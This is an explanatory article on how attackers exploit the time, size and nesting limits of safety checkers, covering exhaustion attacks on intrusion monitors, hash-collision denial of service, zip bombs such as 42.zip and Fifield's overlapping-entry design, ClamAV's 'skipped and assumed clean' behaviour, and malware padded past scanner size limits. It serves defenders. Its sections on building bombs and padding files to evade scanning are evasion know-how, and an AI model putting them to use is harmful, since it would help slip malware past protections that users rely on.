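# How the known time, size and depth limits of safety checks are exploited

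## What a bounded safety check is and how its limits are exploited

An automated safety check is a program that inspects an item and decides whether it is dangerous. The item may be an email attachment, a web request, a piece of software or a message to a chatbot. Because time and memory are finite, the program's designers set a point at which it must stop. A program with such a stopping point is a *bounded checker*. Its *limit*, or *budget*, is the most time, memory, data, nesting depth (layers of files inside files), steps or tokens that it may use on one item. Attackers have long exploited these limits. Some send items that take so much work to check that the checker can do little else. Others put the harmful part beyond the point where the checker stops looking.

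### Why a checker has to stop

The most obvious reason to limit safety checks is volume. According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), the company screens 5 billion emails a day for malware and phishing, or about 58,000 a second. One more second of computing on each message would keep about 58,000 processor cores busy around the clock. Microsoft also counts 4.7 million new malware file blocks every day in its latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026).

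People who write hostile items can also deliberately make them take a lot of time or memory to check. For example, a small compressed archive may unpack into far more data than the machine can hold. Some analyses never end. If a program contains an infinite loop, a checker that waits for it to finish will wait forever, and no general method can tell in advance which programs will stop.

Designers therefore limit several quantities at once. ClamAV's *clamd.conf*, the manual page for the settings of a widely used open-source antivirus program, gives these defaults:

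| What the limit counts | Default |
|---|---|
| Time for one scan | 120 seconds |
| Size of one file | 100 MB |
| Total data scanned for one input, unpacked contents included | 400 MB |
| Nesting depth (an archive inside an archive, and so on) | 17 layers |
| Files inside one container | 10,000 |
| Calls to the pattern-matching function in one search | 10,000 |

The last row needs explanation. Checkers search for suspicious patterns of text, and some patterns can match in so many ways that the search tries an enormous number of combinations before it fails. A cap on matching steps stops the search early. Checkers built on language models also have a limit on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model takes as input.

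### Fail open, fail closed, or report an unfinished check

Suppose a checker that reads at most 100 pages receives a 150-page document and finds nothing wrong in the first 100. Its *coverage*, the share of the material it examined, is two thirds. (For a checker that watches a program run, coverage is the share of the running time.) The checker can then *fail open* by passing the document, *fail closed* by refusing it or holding it back, or return an *unfinished verdict* by reporting that it stopped at page 100. An unfinished verdict is a separate result from "clean" and "harmful".

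The terms "fail-open" and "fail-closed" are older than most of the cases they now describe. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, applied them to whole systems. When a fail-open firewall crashes, the network stays reachable but unguarded, while a fail-closed firewall cuts the network off. The paper focuses on network intrusion detection systems, which read copies of passing traffic and raise an alarm at signs of attack. Because such a system only reads copies, traffic keeps flowing when it crashes, so it fails open regardless of its designers' intentions.

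Other systems fail open by design. According to MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, designers usually choose this to keep the product working and to save on administration and support. Administrators may then believe in a protection they no longer have. In one of the entry's examples, a network switch has limited space for the table of addresses it uses to send each message only where it belongs. When an attacker overfills the table with false addresses, some switches start broadcasting every message, and an eavesdropper on the same network receives them all.

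Failing closed also causes problems. Honest people write 150-page documents, and if a checker refuses them all, its operators will soon raise its limit or stop letting it refuse documents. An attacker who can push the checker to its limit at will can also hold up legitimate traffic. Ptacek and Newsham described a similar problem in monitors that block attackers automatically. An attacker can forge traffic that seems to come from an innocent address and get the monitor to cut that address off, even if it belongs to a server on which the whole network depends.

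Some products report when a check did not finish. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses* describes a service that runs a submitted file through many antivirus engines and sorts each engine's result into a category. "Timeout", "failure" and "type-unsupported" are separate categories from "harmless", "undetected" and "malicious". OPSWAT's *Scan result codes and explanations*, which covers the company's MetaDefender file scanner, lists the result "Exceeded Archive Depth". ClamAV can flag files that exceed its size or nesting limits, but the option is off by default, and ClamAV reports the flag as a virus name, so an unfinished check looks like a detection.

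When a checker returns an "unfinished" verdict, a person or another program still has to decide whether to hold the item or release it. If a mail server delivers everything not marked "malicious", the system fails open, even if the checker correctly reported that it did not finish.

### Exhaustion and limit evasion

*Exhaustion* is an attack that makes the checker use so many resources on one item that it slows, crashes or neglects other items. Ptacek and Newsham listed processor time, memory, disk space and network bandwidth among the resources an attacker can use up in a network monitor. They explained that the monitor tends to fail before the machines it guards because each machine handles only its own traffic, whereas the monitor reads the traffic of all of them and has to reconstruct what each one is doing with it.

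Attackers often exhaust a check only to prepare for another attack. In *Overload attacks*, Paxson (1997) described an attacker who first overloads a monitor so it can't keep up, then carries out an intrusion it would ordinarily have detected. Vern Paxson had written such a monitor, called Bro, and was working out how others might attack it.

*Limit evasion* is getting harmful content past a checker by making it appear or occur beyond the point where checking stops. In the 150-page document, the harmful passage is on page 101 or later. If the check has a time limit, a malicious program can stay idle until the checker has finished watching it.

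Ptacek and Newsham documented an early case. A monitor keeps a record of each open connection so that it can recognise an attack spread over several packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Connections can stay open and silent for much longer than the monitor can store their records, so it discards the records of quiet ones after a while. An attacker who pauses long enough between packets can prevent the monitor from ever holding all the pieces at once. Ptacek and Newsham called this the "Sneakers" attack, after a film in which Robert Redford gets past an alarm system in a similar way. An attacker can evade the limit more quickly by exhausting the monitor's memory with meaningless connections, which forces it to discard older records early.

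The two attacks call for opposite remedies. Raising the limit leaves less unexamined but lets each hostile item consume more of the machine's resources, and lowering it does the reverse. A checker that runs *k* scans in parallel, each for at most *L* seconds, has a guaranteed throughput of only *k*/*L* items a second.

ClamAV's defaults allow ten scanning threads and 120 seconds a scan. If every file ran to the time limit, the program would scan five files a minute. A ten-minute limit would reduce that to one, and a 12-second limit would raise it to fifty but leave any file that needed longer unfinished. Ordinary files take a small fraction of the time allowed, so the worst case matters only if somebody can cause it. The warnings that ClamAV's developers attach to the limits in the table all concern values that are too high or limits that are switched off. For the time limit, they warn of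 denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable. The danger of setting limits too low appears only in a statement that ClamAV does not scan files above the size limit.

More hardware eases the conflict, because it raises *k*. How much it helps depends on what it costs the attacker to keep up.

### Cheap to send, expensive to check

Exploiting a limit usually takes the attacker little effort. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, described the general form of this imbalance between the attacker's effort and the defender's. Programmers like methods that are fast on typical input, and they accept that a few unlikely inputs will be slow. This works well if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can choose a slow input every time.

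Their main example was the hash table, a structure that spreads items over many numbered "buckets" so that a program can find any item quickly. Adding *n* items normally takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*. If all the items fall into the same bucket, the program has to compare each new item with every item already there. That takes 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1), or *n*(*n* − 1)/2, comparisons, which is about four billion for 90,000 items.

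Crosby and Wallach tried it on two versions of the programming language Perl. Loading some 90,000 short strings chosen to collide took 6,506 seconds in one version and 6,838 in the other. When they fed each version the strings meant for the other, it finished in under two seconds. At 24 characters each, the strings total around two megabytes. Finding them took about an hour of processor time, compared with nearly two hours for the victim to load them. That ratio understates the attacker's advantage, since the attacker can prepare the strings in advance and reuse them, and doubling the number of strings would quadruple the victim's work.

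The experiment on Bro was more telling for safety checks. On the test machine, Bro could process about 1,200 connection-opening packets a second, but only 24 a second when the packets were chosen to collide in one of its hash tables. A stream of 16 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem, delivers about 40 such packets a second, so Bro fell behind and the operating system began to discard unread traffic. The more effective of two attack variants at that speed made Bro lose 71% of its incoming traffic, so anything else that passed through during the attack had a good chance of going unexamined.

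Crosby and Wallach measured these speeds on a 450 MHz processor of that period, with only one of Bro's detectors switched on. They also pointed out that a plain flood of about 400 kilobits a second would have saturated the same machine. The crafted packets overloaded it with roughly one twenty-fifth of that traffic, and this ratio, unlike the absolute speeds, carries over to newer machines.

Crosby and Wallach cite an earlier demonstration, from 1996, in which nested tables on a web page forced a browser to do disproportionate work. Many later attacks use the same idea. Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, place attacks on slow text-pattern searches in the same family, which they define as attacks whose input takes little work to create and a lot of work to process.

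Crosby and Wallach found several limits in use that defend against such attacks. The Apache web server by default accepts at most 100 header fields in a request, few enough that even the slow case is quick. Dan Bernstein's cache for internet address lookups stops searching a bucket after 100 entries and proceeds as if the answer were not stored. But a limit has to be low enough to keep the worst case fast. Crosby and Wallach report Florian Weimer's finding that 400 packets a second could overload a four-processor Linux server through a table that already had a size limit.

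Bernstein's cache loses a little time when it stops early, because it has to look the address up again, but when a safety check stops early, nobody knows whether the item is harmful.

Crosby and Wallach preferred to get rid of the slow case. Their remedy, universal hashing, picks the rule for assigning buckets at random when the program starts, so an attacker cannot work out which inputs will collide. The slowdown was modest. In their benchmark on data too large for the processor's fast memory, one such function handled 33 megabytes a second, against 50 for the crudest alternative. A better algorithm makes it easier to defend against both attacks, since the same limit then covers more material. It helps only where a poor algorithm made the check slow, because a document of 150 pages takes longer to read than one of 100 under any method.

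### How attackers learn where a limit lies

Attackers can often look up a check's limits. ClamAV's developers publish every default in the table above, and administrators need the figures to set the program up. Source code can also reveal the limits. Paxson (1997), in *Attacks on the monitor*, assumed that attackers had Bro's algorithms and full source code but not the policy script, the file of local rules that each site writes for itself and ought to guard. Crosby and Wallach likewise assumed that attackers had access to the source, and rejected secrecy as a defence.

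An attacker who has no documents or code can still work out how a checker behaves by testing it. Most commercial monitors in 1998 had secret designs, so Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular as black boxes. They sent many variations of one well-known attack on web servers past each product and noted whether it raised an alarm, while a target machine recorded what arrived. From the results they deduced how each product handled traffic, and all four proved vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. They could see each product's console, which an outsider attacking someone else's network cannot. But anyone who obtains a copy of the product can watch its console, and what they learn is likely to hold for every customer who has kept the default settings. An attacker who learns how a checker works and adapts the attack to it is called an *adaptive adversary*.

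Paxson still saw some value in uncertainty and suggested keeping attackers unsure of a monitor's exact power and typical load. An attacker trying to overload the monitor cannot easily tell whether it has lost enough traffic to miss the intrusion. This advice works better for load, which changes from hour to hour, than for a fixed limit included in every copy of the software. Paxson was also wary of fixed rules for coping with stress. For example, an overloaded monitor might stop capturing web traffic because it makes up so much of the total. An attacker who knows this rule can overload the monitor and then attack over the web.

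## Decompression bombs

A *decompression bomb* is a small file that unpacks into an enormous amount of data. Most use the zip format, hence the more common name "zip bomb". Antivirus programs have to unpack a compressed file before they can search its contents, so their work depends on the unpacked size, which the file's creator controls. Attackers originally used decompression bombs to tie up antivirus software while they smuggled malware past it, according to PortSwigger's *Decompression could give modern web apps a touch of the bends*.

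### Why one round of unpacking has a ceiling

A file's *compression ratio* is its unpacked size divided by its packed size. DEFLATE, the method that zip programs most commonly support, replaces repeated material with short instructions to copy an earlier passage. Its ratios typically range from 2:1 to 5:1, according to *Technical Details*, a page about the widely used compression library zlib. A file containing only zeros shrinks much further. In one test, 50 MB of zeros compressed to roughly 49 kB.

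Even a file like that cannot shrink without limit. Each copy instruction contains a length (how much to copy) and a distance (how far back to find it), and each of these takes up at least one bit. One instruction can produce at most 258 bytes. A compressed byte has eight bits, enough for at most four instructions, so it can expand to at most 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes.

Under this ceiling, a single round of unpacking can turn a 42 kB attachment into at most about 44 MB of data, and a 10 MB attachment into at most about 10 GB, as long as the program unpacks each compressed byte only once.

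### Nesting and the depth limit

When DEFLATE compresses a long run of zeros, the output is also very repetitive, so compressing it again shrinks it further. Each layer can multiply the ratio by up to 1,032, and two layers can exceed a million to one.

The best-known zip bomb, 42.zip, is named for its size, 42 kB. It contains 16 zip archives, each of which contains 16 more, and so on for five layers. Each of the million or so archives at the bottom holds one 4.3 GB file. *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) reports that the first round of unpacking yields only 0.6 MB, but unpacking every layer yields 4.5 petabytes (4.5 million GB), about 106 billion times the size of the original file.

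Because the large files are all in the bottom layer, a limit on nesting depth defeats the bomb. A scanner that stops after three rounds of unpacking has produced 4,096 small archives and none of the 4.3 GB files. Some archives contain an exact copy of themselves, so a scanner that tried to open every layer would never finish. The smallest that Fifield lists is 440 bytes.

Antivirus makers therefore limited how many layers their products would open, though not always to fewer than six. ClamAV now opens up to 17 layers by default, enough to reach the bottom of 42.zip, so its limits on file size and total data have to stop the scan.

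Other formats allow nesting too. A PDF document can apply DEFLATE to the same content several times, and Fifield cites Didier Stevens, who fitted 1 GB into a 2.6 kB PDF that way.

### Fifield's bomb and quadratic growth

Most ordinary unzip programs open only one layer, so 42.zip doesn't harm them. David Fifield looked for a bomb that would expand fully in a single round of decompression and still exceed an expansion ratio of 1,032 to one.

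A zip file ends with an index, the central directory, which lists the files inside and where each one begins. Normally each entry points to its own compressed data, but in Fifield's construction many entries point to one highly compressed block. An unzip program unpacks that block again for every entry. DEFLATE's limit on the compression ratio still applies each time, but the program reads each compressed byte hundreds or thousands of times. A limit on nesting depth does not help, because the archive has only one layer.

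| File | Packed size | After one round | With every layer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.zip | 42 kB | 0.6 MB | 4.5 PB |
| Fifield's small example | 42 kB | 5.5 GB | 5.5 GB |
| Fifield's larger example | 10 MB | 281 TB | 281 TB |
| Fifield's example with 64-bit extensions | 46 MB | 4.5 PB | 4.5 PB |

The output grows with the square of the file's size. It is roughly the unpacked size of the shared block times the number of entries that use it, and a file twice as large has room to double both. Doubling the small example to 84 kB would therefore produce about 22 GB instead of 5.5 GB.

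The published sizes fit this rule. The 10 MB example is about 233 times as large as the 42 kB one and produces about 51,500 times as much data, close to the square of 233, about 54,000. The output falls slightly short because the basic zip format allows at most 65,535 files of about 4.3 GB each, a total of 281 TB. The 64-bit extensions remove that limit, but fewer programs support them.

The bomb will most likely fail against a "streaming" unzip program, which reads the file from beginning to end without consulting the index first, and so extracts one file and stops. It works on most other unzip programs. Many other formats are also zip files, including Android apps, Java packages and LibreOffice documents.

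XML, a text format for structured data, can expand in a similar way without any compression. An XML document may define an abbreviation, called an entity, and use it inside the definitions of other entities. In the attack known as "billion laughs", each definition consists of ten copies of the one before. After nine steps, a document of under a kilobyte stands for a billion copies of the word "lol", about 3 GB of text, and a program that expands them all runs out of memory. A limit on how deeply definitions may nest stops this version but not a flatter one, in which a document defines a single very long entity and uses it thousands of times. As with Fifield's zip file, the output of the flat version grows quadratically because a larger document has room for both a longer entity and more uses of it. A parser can stop both versions by limiting the total size of the expanded text.

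### What happened to the scanners

In *clamav: denial of service through "better zip bomb"* (August 2019), Böck reported that Fifield's sample files caused extreme processor load and extremely long scans in ClamAV. The problem was worst when ClamAV ran as a background service, where interrupting a scan did not stop the work and administrators could not shut the service down cleanly. Many mail servers use ClamAV to scan incoming messages, so Böck warned that the bomb could be an effective way to make a server unusable. Administrators could protect themselves by switching off archive scanning, but Böck pointed out that no compressed files would then be scanned. An attacker who forced that choice could follow up with ordinary malware in a zip file.

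ClamAV's developers needed two attempts to fix the flaw. According to ClamAV (2019), the version released on 5 August looked for the overlapping entries typical of Fifield's files. Fifield found a way around this almost immediately, because the check compared only adjacent pairs of files. On 21 August the developers released another version, which introduced the default limit of 120 seconds per scan shown in the table above.

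The time limit reduced the damage a bomb could do, but a 42 kB file could still occupy a scanning thread for two minutes. An attacker could keep all ten default threads busy by sending five such files a minute, which takes only about 28 kilobits a second. The verdict was also unreliable. In *Bug#941850*, Lefeuvre (2019) scanned the small example twice in October with the repaired version. ClamAV returned "OK" after 121 seconds the first time and reported overlapping files after 52 seconds the second.

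Fifield cites Tavis Ormandy's observation that on VirusTotal, Google's multi-engine scanning service, fifteen engines timed out on the 10 MB example and thirteen on the 42 kB one. A timeout shows only that an engine did not finish in the time VirusTotal gave it, and the same product may have behaved differently on a customer's machine. No engine timed out on the 46 MB file. Fifield suggests this may be because some did not support the 64-bit extensions. If so, they finished quickly because they could not read the contents.

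### Was UnZip at fault?

UnZip is the standard program for opening zip files on Unix systems. In June 2019 Mark Adler, who co-wrote zlib, wrote a patch that makes UnZip reject any archive with overlapping entries. *Detect and reject a zip bomb using overlapped entries* (Adler, 2019) calls such archives invalid. In July the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed the problem as CVE-2019-13232, which it attributes to UnZip's mishandling of the overlap.

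Fifield disputed that this was a vulnerability, or even a bug. UnZip reads the index and unpacks what it finds there, which is a natural way to write such a program and, as far as Fifield could tell, does not violate the zip specification.

Linux vendors responded differently to the flaw. SUSE decided to do nothing. Red Hat rated the impact as low (Arunesh, 2019, *unzip*). It fixed versions 7 and 8 of its system in 2020 but planned no fix for versions 5 and 6. Rapid7 rates the flaw's severity at 3.3 out of 10 but lists updates for more than a dozen products.

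Debian adopted Adler's patch, but its developers disagreed about whether the flaw mattered. Salvatore Bonaccorso had marked it "unimportant", arguing that any server that unpacks files automatically needs resource limits anyway. Markus Koschany (2019), in *Re: unzip security update*, replied that this assumed all operators protect their servers properly, and "we all know this is not true in real life". Koschany added that ordinary users might open a bomb attached to a spam message and find their hard disk full within minutes.

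Fifield considers both Debian's and SUSE's choices defensible. Koschany's argument is strongest for home users, because nobody has set a limit for them. But it is an argument for limiting how much UnZip may write. Adler's patch does not do this, so a bomb without overlapping entries would still fill the disk.

### Recognising bombs or capping the work

Adler's patch soon caused false alarms. Firefox includes a file called omni.ja, a zip container with its index at the start instead of the end. The patched UnZip flagged it as a bomb, which caused problems for people building Firefox from source. According to Debian's *DLA 1846-2 unzip regression update*, the file contained no overlaps, and a corrected UnZip accepted it. Omni.ja did break the zip standard, as Koschany noted, but UnZip had previously reported the problem and extracted the file anyway. The patch also caused problems with certain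 Java packages.

Fifield agrees that overlapping entries are easy to detect but argues that detecting them is not enough. Some zip bombs do not use overlaps, and some malicious zip files are not bombs. Inspecting an archive with a separate program before the main program opens it is also unreliable. There is no agreed method of finding the index, so the two programs may find different indexes and disagree about which files the archive contains. A scanner cannot reliably reject oversized archives by adding up the sizes stated in the index, because those sizes may be false.

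Fifield advises setting external limits on the time, memory and disk space the unpacking program can use, whatever the file contains. Checking for known bombs first is still useful because it saves the time they would use up, but the limits are needed for bombs that nobody has recognised.

Fifield tried the bombs on a local copy of the software behind Mozilla's site for browser add-ons, which already had a time limit on extraction. The files expanded as fast as the disk allowed until the system killed the process at the time limit and later deleted its output. A time limit is not sufficient by itself, because a disk that accepts 500 MB a second can take in 60 GB in two minutes, enough to fill many servers' free space.

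Another defense is a strict parser, such as the one Joran Dirk Greef published shortly after Fifield's article. It rejects any archive with irregularities such as overlapping files or unused space between files, so that later programs receive only archives that are easy to read. Like Adler's patch, it may reject some valid files. That is acceptable for a service that can ask people to send a tidier archive, but less so for a mail server. An outside limit also rejects valid files if they are large enough, unless the operator lets files through when their checks don't finish.

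### New limits in urllib3, and the gaps in them

Programmers were still adding basic decompression limits in 2025, for example to urllib3, a library that Python programs use to fetch data over the web. Web servers often compress what they send, and they may apply several compression methods in sequence. The receiving program then has to undo each one, much like the layers of 42.zip.

*CVE-2025-66418 & CVE-2025-66471 fixed in urllib3 2.6.0* (Coopersmith, 2025) relays two warnings from urllib3's developers, each with a severity of 8.9 out of 10. A malicious server could require a virtually unlimited number of decompression steps. Also, when a program asked for a small piece of a response, such as 256 bytes, the library could unpack far more and hold the rest in memory.

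Version 2.6.0, released in December 2025, allows at most five decompression steps. The code in *Security fix for CVE-2025-66418* (Volochii, 2025) raises an error if a server lists six, so the library fails closed. The new version was also meant to unpack no more data than the program had requested. This change does more to stop bombs, because five rounds at DEFLATE's maximum compression ratio could in principle multiply the data by about 10<sup>15</sup>.

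It did not cover every route through the library. When a server redirects a program to another address, the redirect message can have contents too. OSV's *GHSA-38jv-5279-wg99* (2026) describes how urllib3 unpacked those contents in full before the program had asked to read anything, and ignored any limits on reading. The developers closed this gap in January 2026 and two more in May, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-44432* (2026) lists. One appeared on the second read of a response compressed with the Brotli method, and the other when the library discarded the rest of a partly read response. urllib3's *Changelog* describes users' overall exposure to the security problems fixed in May as marginal. In September the developers fixed a related fault that could cause an infinite loop in one form of DEFLATE streaming.

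The redirect flaw in urllib3 has a published severity score of 7.5, compared with 3.3 for UnZip's flaw. The score for urllib3, which unpacks data without anyone choosing to open a file, is based on a remote attacker and a serious loss of service, while UnZip's is based on a local attacker and a minor loss.

The later repairs support Fifield's advice. A limit inside a library works only if every function that unpacks data enforces it, and urllib3's developers missed three cases. A memory limit on the whole program would have contained all three, although the program might then have crashed. Stopping the infinite loop required a time limit, since a program can run forever without using more memory.

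## Antivirus scan limits and files passed without a full scan

Antivirus programs need limits partly because of decompression bombs, but harmless files and deliberately enlarged malware also exceed those limits. ClamAV's developers publish its limits, its source code and much of their correspondence with users, so readers can trace in detail what happens to such files.

### What each ClamAV limit covers

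The table shows the five most important limits from the earlier list, with their defaults from ClamAV's current manual and what each limit leaves unscanned.

| Setting | Default | What ClamAV leaves unscanned |
|---|---|---|
| MaxFileSize | 100 MB | Any larger file, whether it arrives alone or inside an archive |
| MaxScanSize | 400 MB | Contents that would take one input over this total |
| MaxRecursion | 17 layers | Anything nested more deeply |
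| MaxFiles | 10,000 | Further files in the same archive or document |
| MaxScanTime | 120 seconds | Whatever remains when the time runs out |

MaxFileSize limits the size of each file, while MaxScanSize limits the total data ClamAV scans for one input, counting both an archive and its contents. A 90 MB archive that unpacks into four 90 MB files comes to 450 MB, so ClamAV cannot scan all of it, even though every file is under 100 MB. Unpacking the archive first and scanning the files one by one would give a full scan.

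Max Allan, who wrote to the ClamAV users' mailing list in 2021, may have run into this effect. ClamAV reported that a zip file exceeded a limit but scanned the same files without trouble once Allan unpacked them. However, Allan believed that every limit was far higher than anything in the archive, so the cause may have been something else.

ClamAV has lower size limits for some kinds of analysis. According to the manual, it does not scan web pages above 40 MB or scripts above 20 MB, and it looks for embedded Windows programs only in files of 40 MB or less. An administrator can raise the general file limit to at most 2 GB, because the program's design prevents it from scanning larger files.

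In May 2022, ClamAV's developers raised the default file limit from 25 to 100 MB and the default total from 100 to 400 MB (ClamAV, 2022). Snyder, a developer, explained in a 2024 reply to a user (*about scan file size changed of clamd.conf*) that threat researchers at Cisco, the company behind ClamAV, had asked for the change so that they could write signatures for larger malware. Malware, like other software, had grown partly because internet connections were faster, disk space was cheaper, and languages such as Go build a lot of supporting code into every program.

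### How a skipped file becomes "OK"

Suppose someone emails a zip archive that contains a 2 MB letter and a 150 MB program. ClamAV opens the archive and scans the letter but skips the program because it exceeds the 100 MB limit. If ClamAV finds nothing wrong, it reports the whole archive as "OK". It has scanned just over 1% of the contents, but the result looks the same as one from a complete scan.

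ClamAV's developers disclose in the help text for its command-line scanner that files over the size limit are "skipped and assumed clean", and they use the same words for scans that run out of time. Snyder's *Adds missing clamscan --max-scantime documentation* amended this text slightly. In Open Build Service's *clamav-document-maxsize.patch*, the maintainers of openSUSE, a version of Linux, add a warning to the manual that scanning stops at the limit and ClamAV marks the file "OK". The warning gives the limits as 25 MB and 100 MB, which have not been ClamAV's defaults since 2022.

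If an administrator turns on AlertExceedsMax, the optional alert for files that exceed a scan limit, ClamAV reports the archive in the example as "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded.MaxFileSize FOUND" and counts it as an infected file. The openSUSE maintainers warn that this result does not imply an infection and that other software must be able to handle it. A mail server that checks only for the word "FOUND" would treat a harmless video over the size limit as malware.

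The alert should not hide a virus that ClamAV has found in the same archive because, according to the manual, it reports real malware by default in preference to results from its heuristics, the rules of thumb it uses alongside its signatures.

### Legitimate files over the limit

In the October 2024 support thread *Messages quarantined for (ClamAV) "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded.MaxFileSize" and "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded.MaxRecursion"*, an administrator of an MDaemon mail server reported that the alert was causing the server to quarantine genuine messages, including some between its own users. It held back about 40 to 50 a day, for some 60 active users. Most were under 1 MB and exceeded the nesting limit rather than a size limit. They contained a file called winmail.dat, a wrapper that Microsoft Outlook puts around attachments.

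MDaemon's support staff suggested raising the limits, but warned that ClamAV might then use up the machine's resources and slow down the mail. The alternative was to switch the alert off, but ClamAV would then report these files as "OK", and malicious ones might get through. The administrator raised the nesting limit to 100, and the thread ends before anyone reports whether that was enough.

Messages that small seem unlikely to contain so many real layers, so ClamAV may have misread the format. The support staff could not reproduce the problem with the sample they received. The server had also flagged a spreadsheet of about 12 MB for exceeding the total scan size limit. An .xlsx file is a zip archive, so its unpacked contents count towards that limit.

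The British government's website, GOV.UK, also holds back documents that ClamAV cannot finish scanning. Its developers' guide *asset-manager* explains that the site scans uploaded files before publishing them. When a document exceeds a limit, the site records an "InfectedFile" error, and anyone who tries to open the document sees "not found".

To fix this, GOV.UK's developers scan the document on their own computers and adjust the limits until it passes. They have raised the limits on the live site several times as a result. The guide's sample command allows 35,000 files, 500 MB per file and 2,000 MB in total, which is three and a half to five times ClamAV's defaults. Raising the limits is safer than switching the alert off, because the document gets a full scan. But the higher limits apply to every later upload, so a hostile file could use more of the server's time.

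An error in how ClamAV recorded the entries of a zip archive caused some alerts about too many files. ClamAV (2025) fixed the error in October 2025.

### Misleading reports and unenforced limits

An administrator willing to raise a limit also has to know which one the file exceeded. In December 2025, Andrew Aitchison told the ClamAV users' list about a scan that had hit the time limit but was reported as exceeding the total scan size limit.

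Snyder, in *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV*, replied that this was probably correct behaviour. When a file inside an archive would exceed the total size limit, ClamAV can skip it, record the problem and continue with smaller files. If the scan then runs out of time, ClamAV records that too, but reports only one of the two problems unless the administrator has asked for every match. This may not explain Aitchison's case, because he reported a scan of 96 seconds with a time limit of two minutes.

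The same discussion had begun when Paul Kosinski was sending files over a network to a separate machine that ran ClamAV. A 170 MB file failed after about 105 MB with the message "Broken Pipe", which did not mention a limit and looked like a network fault. Kosinski recorded the network traffic and suspected a memory-handling error in ClamAV. Snyder thought the cause was StreamMaxLength, a separate 100 MB limit on data received over a network. Kosinski replied that an explicit message would probably have made the problem obvious.

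ClamAV has also failed to keep to its limits. ClamAV (2026) lists at least eight flaws, fixed between July and November 2026, where the program lacked a limit, miscounted or did not enforce the limit it had. One flaw involved InstallShield archives, a format for software installers, and affected every version back to 2009. A hostile archive could make ClamAV write far more temporary data than the limits allowed and fill the disk. Another flaw could make the program skip its usual handling of limits in ALZ archives.

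In November the developers applied the time limit to two parts of the program that had not enforced it. ClamAV has separate code for each file format, so its limits, like urllib3's, have to be enforced in many places.

### Storage systems and download warnings

Companies often store shared files on systems that send each file to an antivirus server before a user can open it. NetApp's ONTAP software has a "scan-mandatory" setting that requires this scan, but according to NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size is exceeded?*, any file above the maximum size goes to the user unscanned even when the setting is on. The default maximum is 2 GB. An administrator who lowered it to 1 MB to save time would exempt every larger file from scanning.

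A high maximum file size also causes problems. NetApp's *vscan timeouts occur when max-file-size is set too high* describes scans that do not finish in time. Users may then be unable to open large files that a lower maximum would have exempted from scanning.

According to an older manual, Oracle's storage systems give administrators more choice. By default, they also let users open files above the maximum size, here 1 GB, without a scan. But a site with stricter requirements can block access to those files and raise the maximum, so that users can open only scanned files. Oracle justifies the default by saying that very large files tend to be databases and the like, which are unlikely to be programs and so less likely to endanger the computers that open them. This is a fair assumption about files that are large for ordinary reasons, but an attacker can deliberately make a program that large.

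Other services let users decide whether to download an unscanned file. Google does not scan Google Drive files larger than 100 MB, and it tells people to be careful when they open a file whose scan failed. Someone who tries to download a larger file sees a warning that it is too large for Google to scan, but can download it anyway. Most people have no better way to check the file than Google had.

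A program that downloads files automatically may not be able to respond to such a warning. A user named brianray reported that a WordPress plugin for fetching files from Google Drive no longer downloaded large files. The same files still downloaded directly from Google Drive after the warning, and brianray asked whether the virus scan could be disabled.

### Malware enlarged to avoid scanning

Attackers have for years made malicious files larger to evade scanners. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in its ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes "binary padding", or adding junk data to a program without changing what it does. The entry lists 31 groups and pieces of malware, but the purpose was not always to make files larger. The group Patchwork, for instance, added four random bytes, apparently to change the file's fingerprint so that it would not match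 lists of known malware.

Other attackers exploited size limits. The hacking group APT29 used large files to avoid products with fixed limits. The Comnie malware, which researchers described in 2018, added 64 MB of junk, and by 2020 the banking malware Grandoreiro had grown to at least 300 MB. Comnie's files would have been too large for ClamAV's old limit of 25 MB but could fit under the current limit of 100 MB, while Grandoreiro's exceed both.

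Some antivirus scanners detect malware even in very large files. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Do you want your Agent Tesla in the 300 MB or 8 kB package?* describes a 300 MB copy of the malware Agent Tesla that would have been under 700 kB without its padding. On VirusTotal, 26 of 64 antivirus engines detected it.

In April 2026, researchers in Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks found attackers distributing Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency, in files disguised as pirated software. Unit 42's *Vidar Stealer Unmasked* analyses 43 samples, 29 of them in groups whose files the attackers had inflated with zeros. The largest file was 491 MB, of which only 2.3 MB was real content. According to Unit 42, most automated systems that test suspicious programs have a size limit of 50 to 100 MB and silently skip anything larger.

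The other campaign used a program that only starts other malware, which the security company Gen named GoFlateLoader. Krejsa reports in *GoFlateLoader* that the program's files are typically 700 to 950 MB, above VirusTotal's 650 MB limit. The program has none of the usual tricks for detecting when it is being analysed, and relies mainly on its size.

Gen's products had protected more than 33,000 users from GoFlateLoader since the start of April. This suggests that the malware was widely distributed, but it also shows that at least one company's products could stop it despite its size. The figure does not cover infections among people using other products.

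Padding adds very little to the size of the download, because a long run of zeros compresses to almost nothing, like the contents of a decompression bomb. Unit 42's 491 MB sample shrinks to about 2.4 MB, so the victim downloads a small archive and unpacks a huge program. The padded file only has to be large enough for the scanner to skip it, whereas a bomb has to overwhelm the scanner.

Unit 42 therefore advises defenders to remove the zeros before they apply a size limit. This would shrink its largest sample to 2.3 MB, well within the limits of the scanners it describes. Removing zeros would not work on the GoFlateLoader files that Gen found with random padding, but random data hardly compresses, so those attackers have to distribute much larger downloads. MITRE considers padding hard to prevent and suggests watching for unusually large programs that contain little real content and then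 start running.

### Archives that scanners cannot open

The attackers in both campaigns also used password-protected archives. A scanner without the password cannot examine the contents, no matter how high its limits are. ClamAV can raise an alert for encrypted archives, but that option is also off by default.

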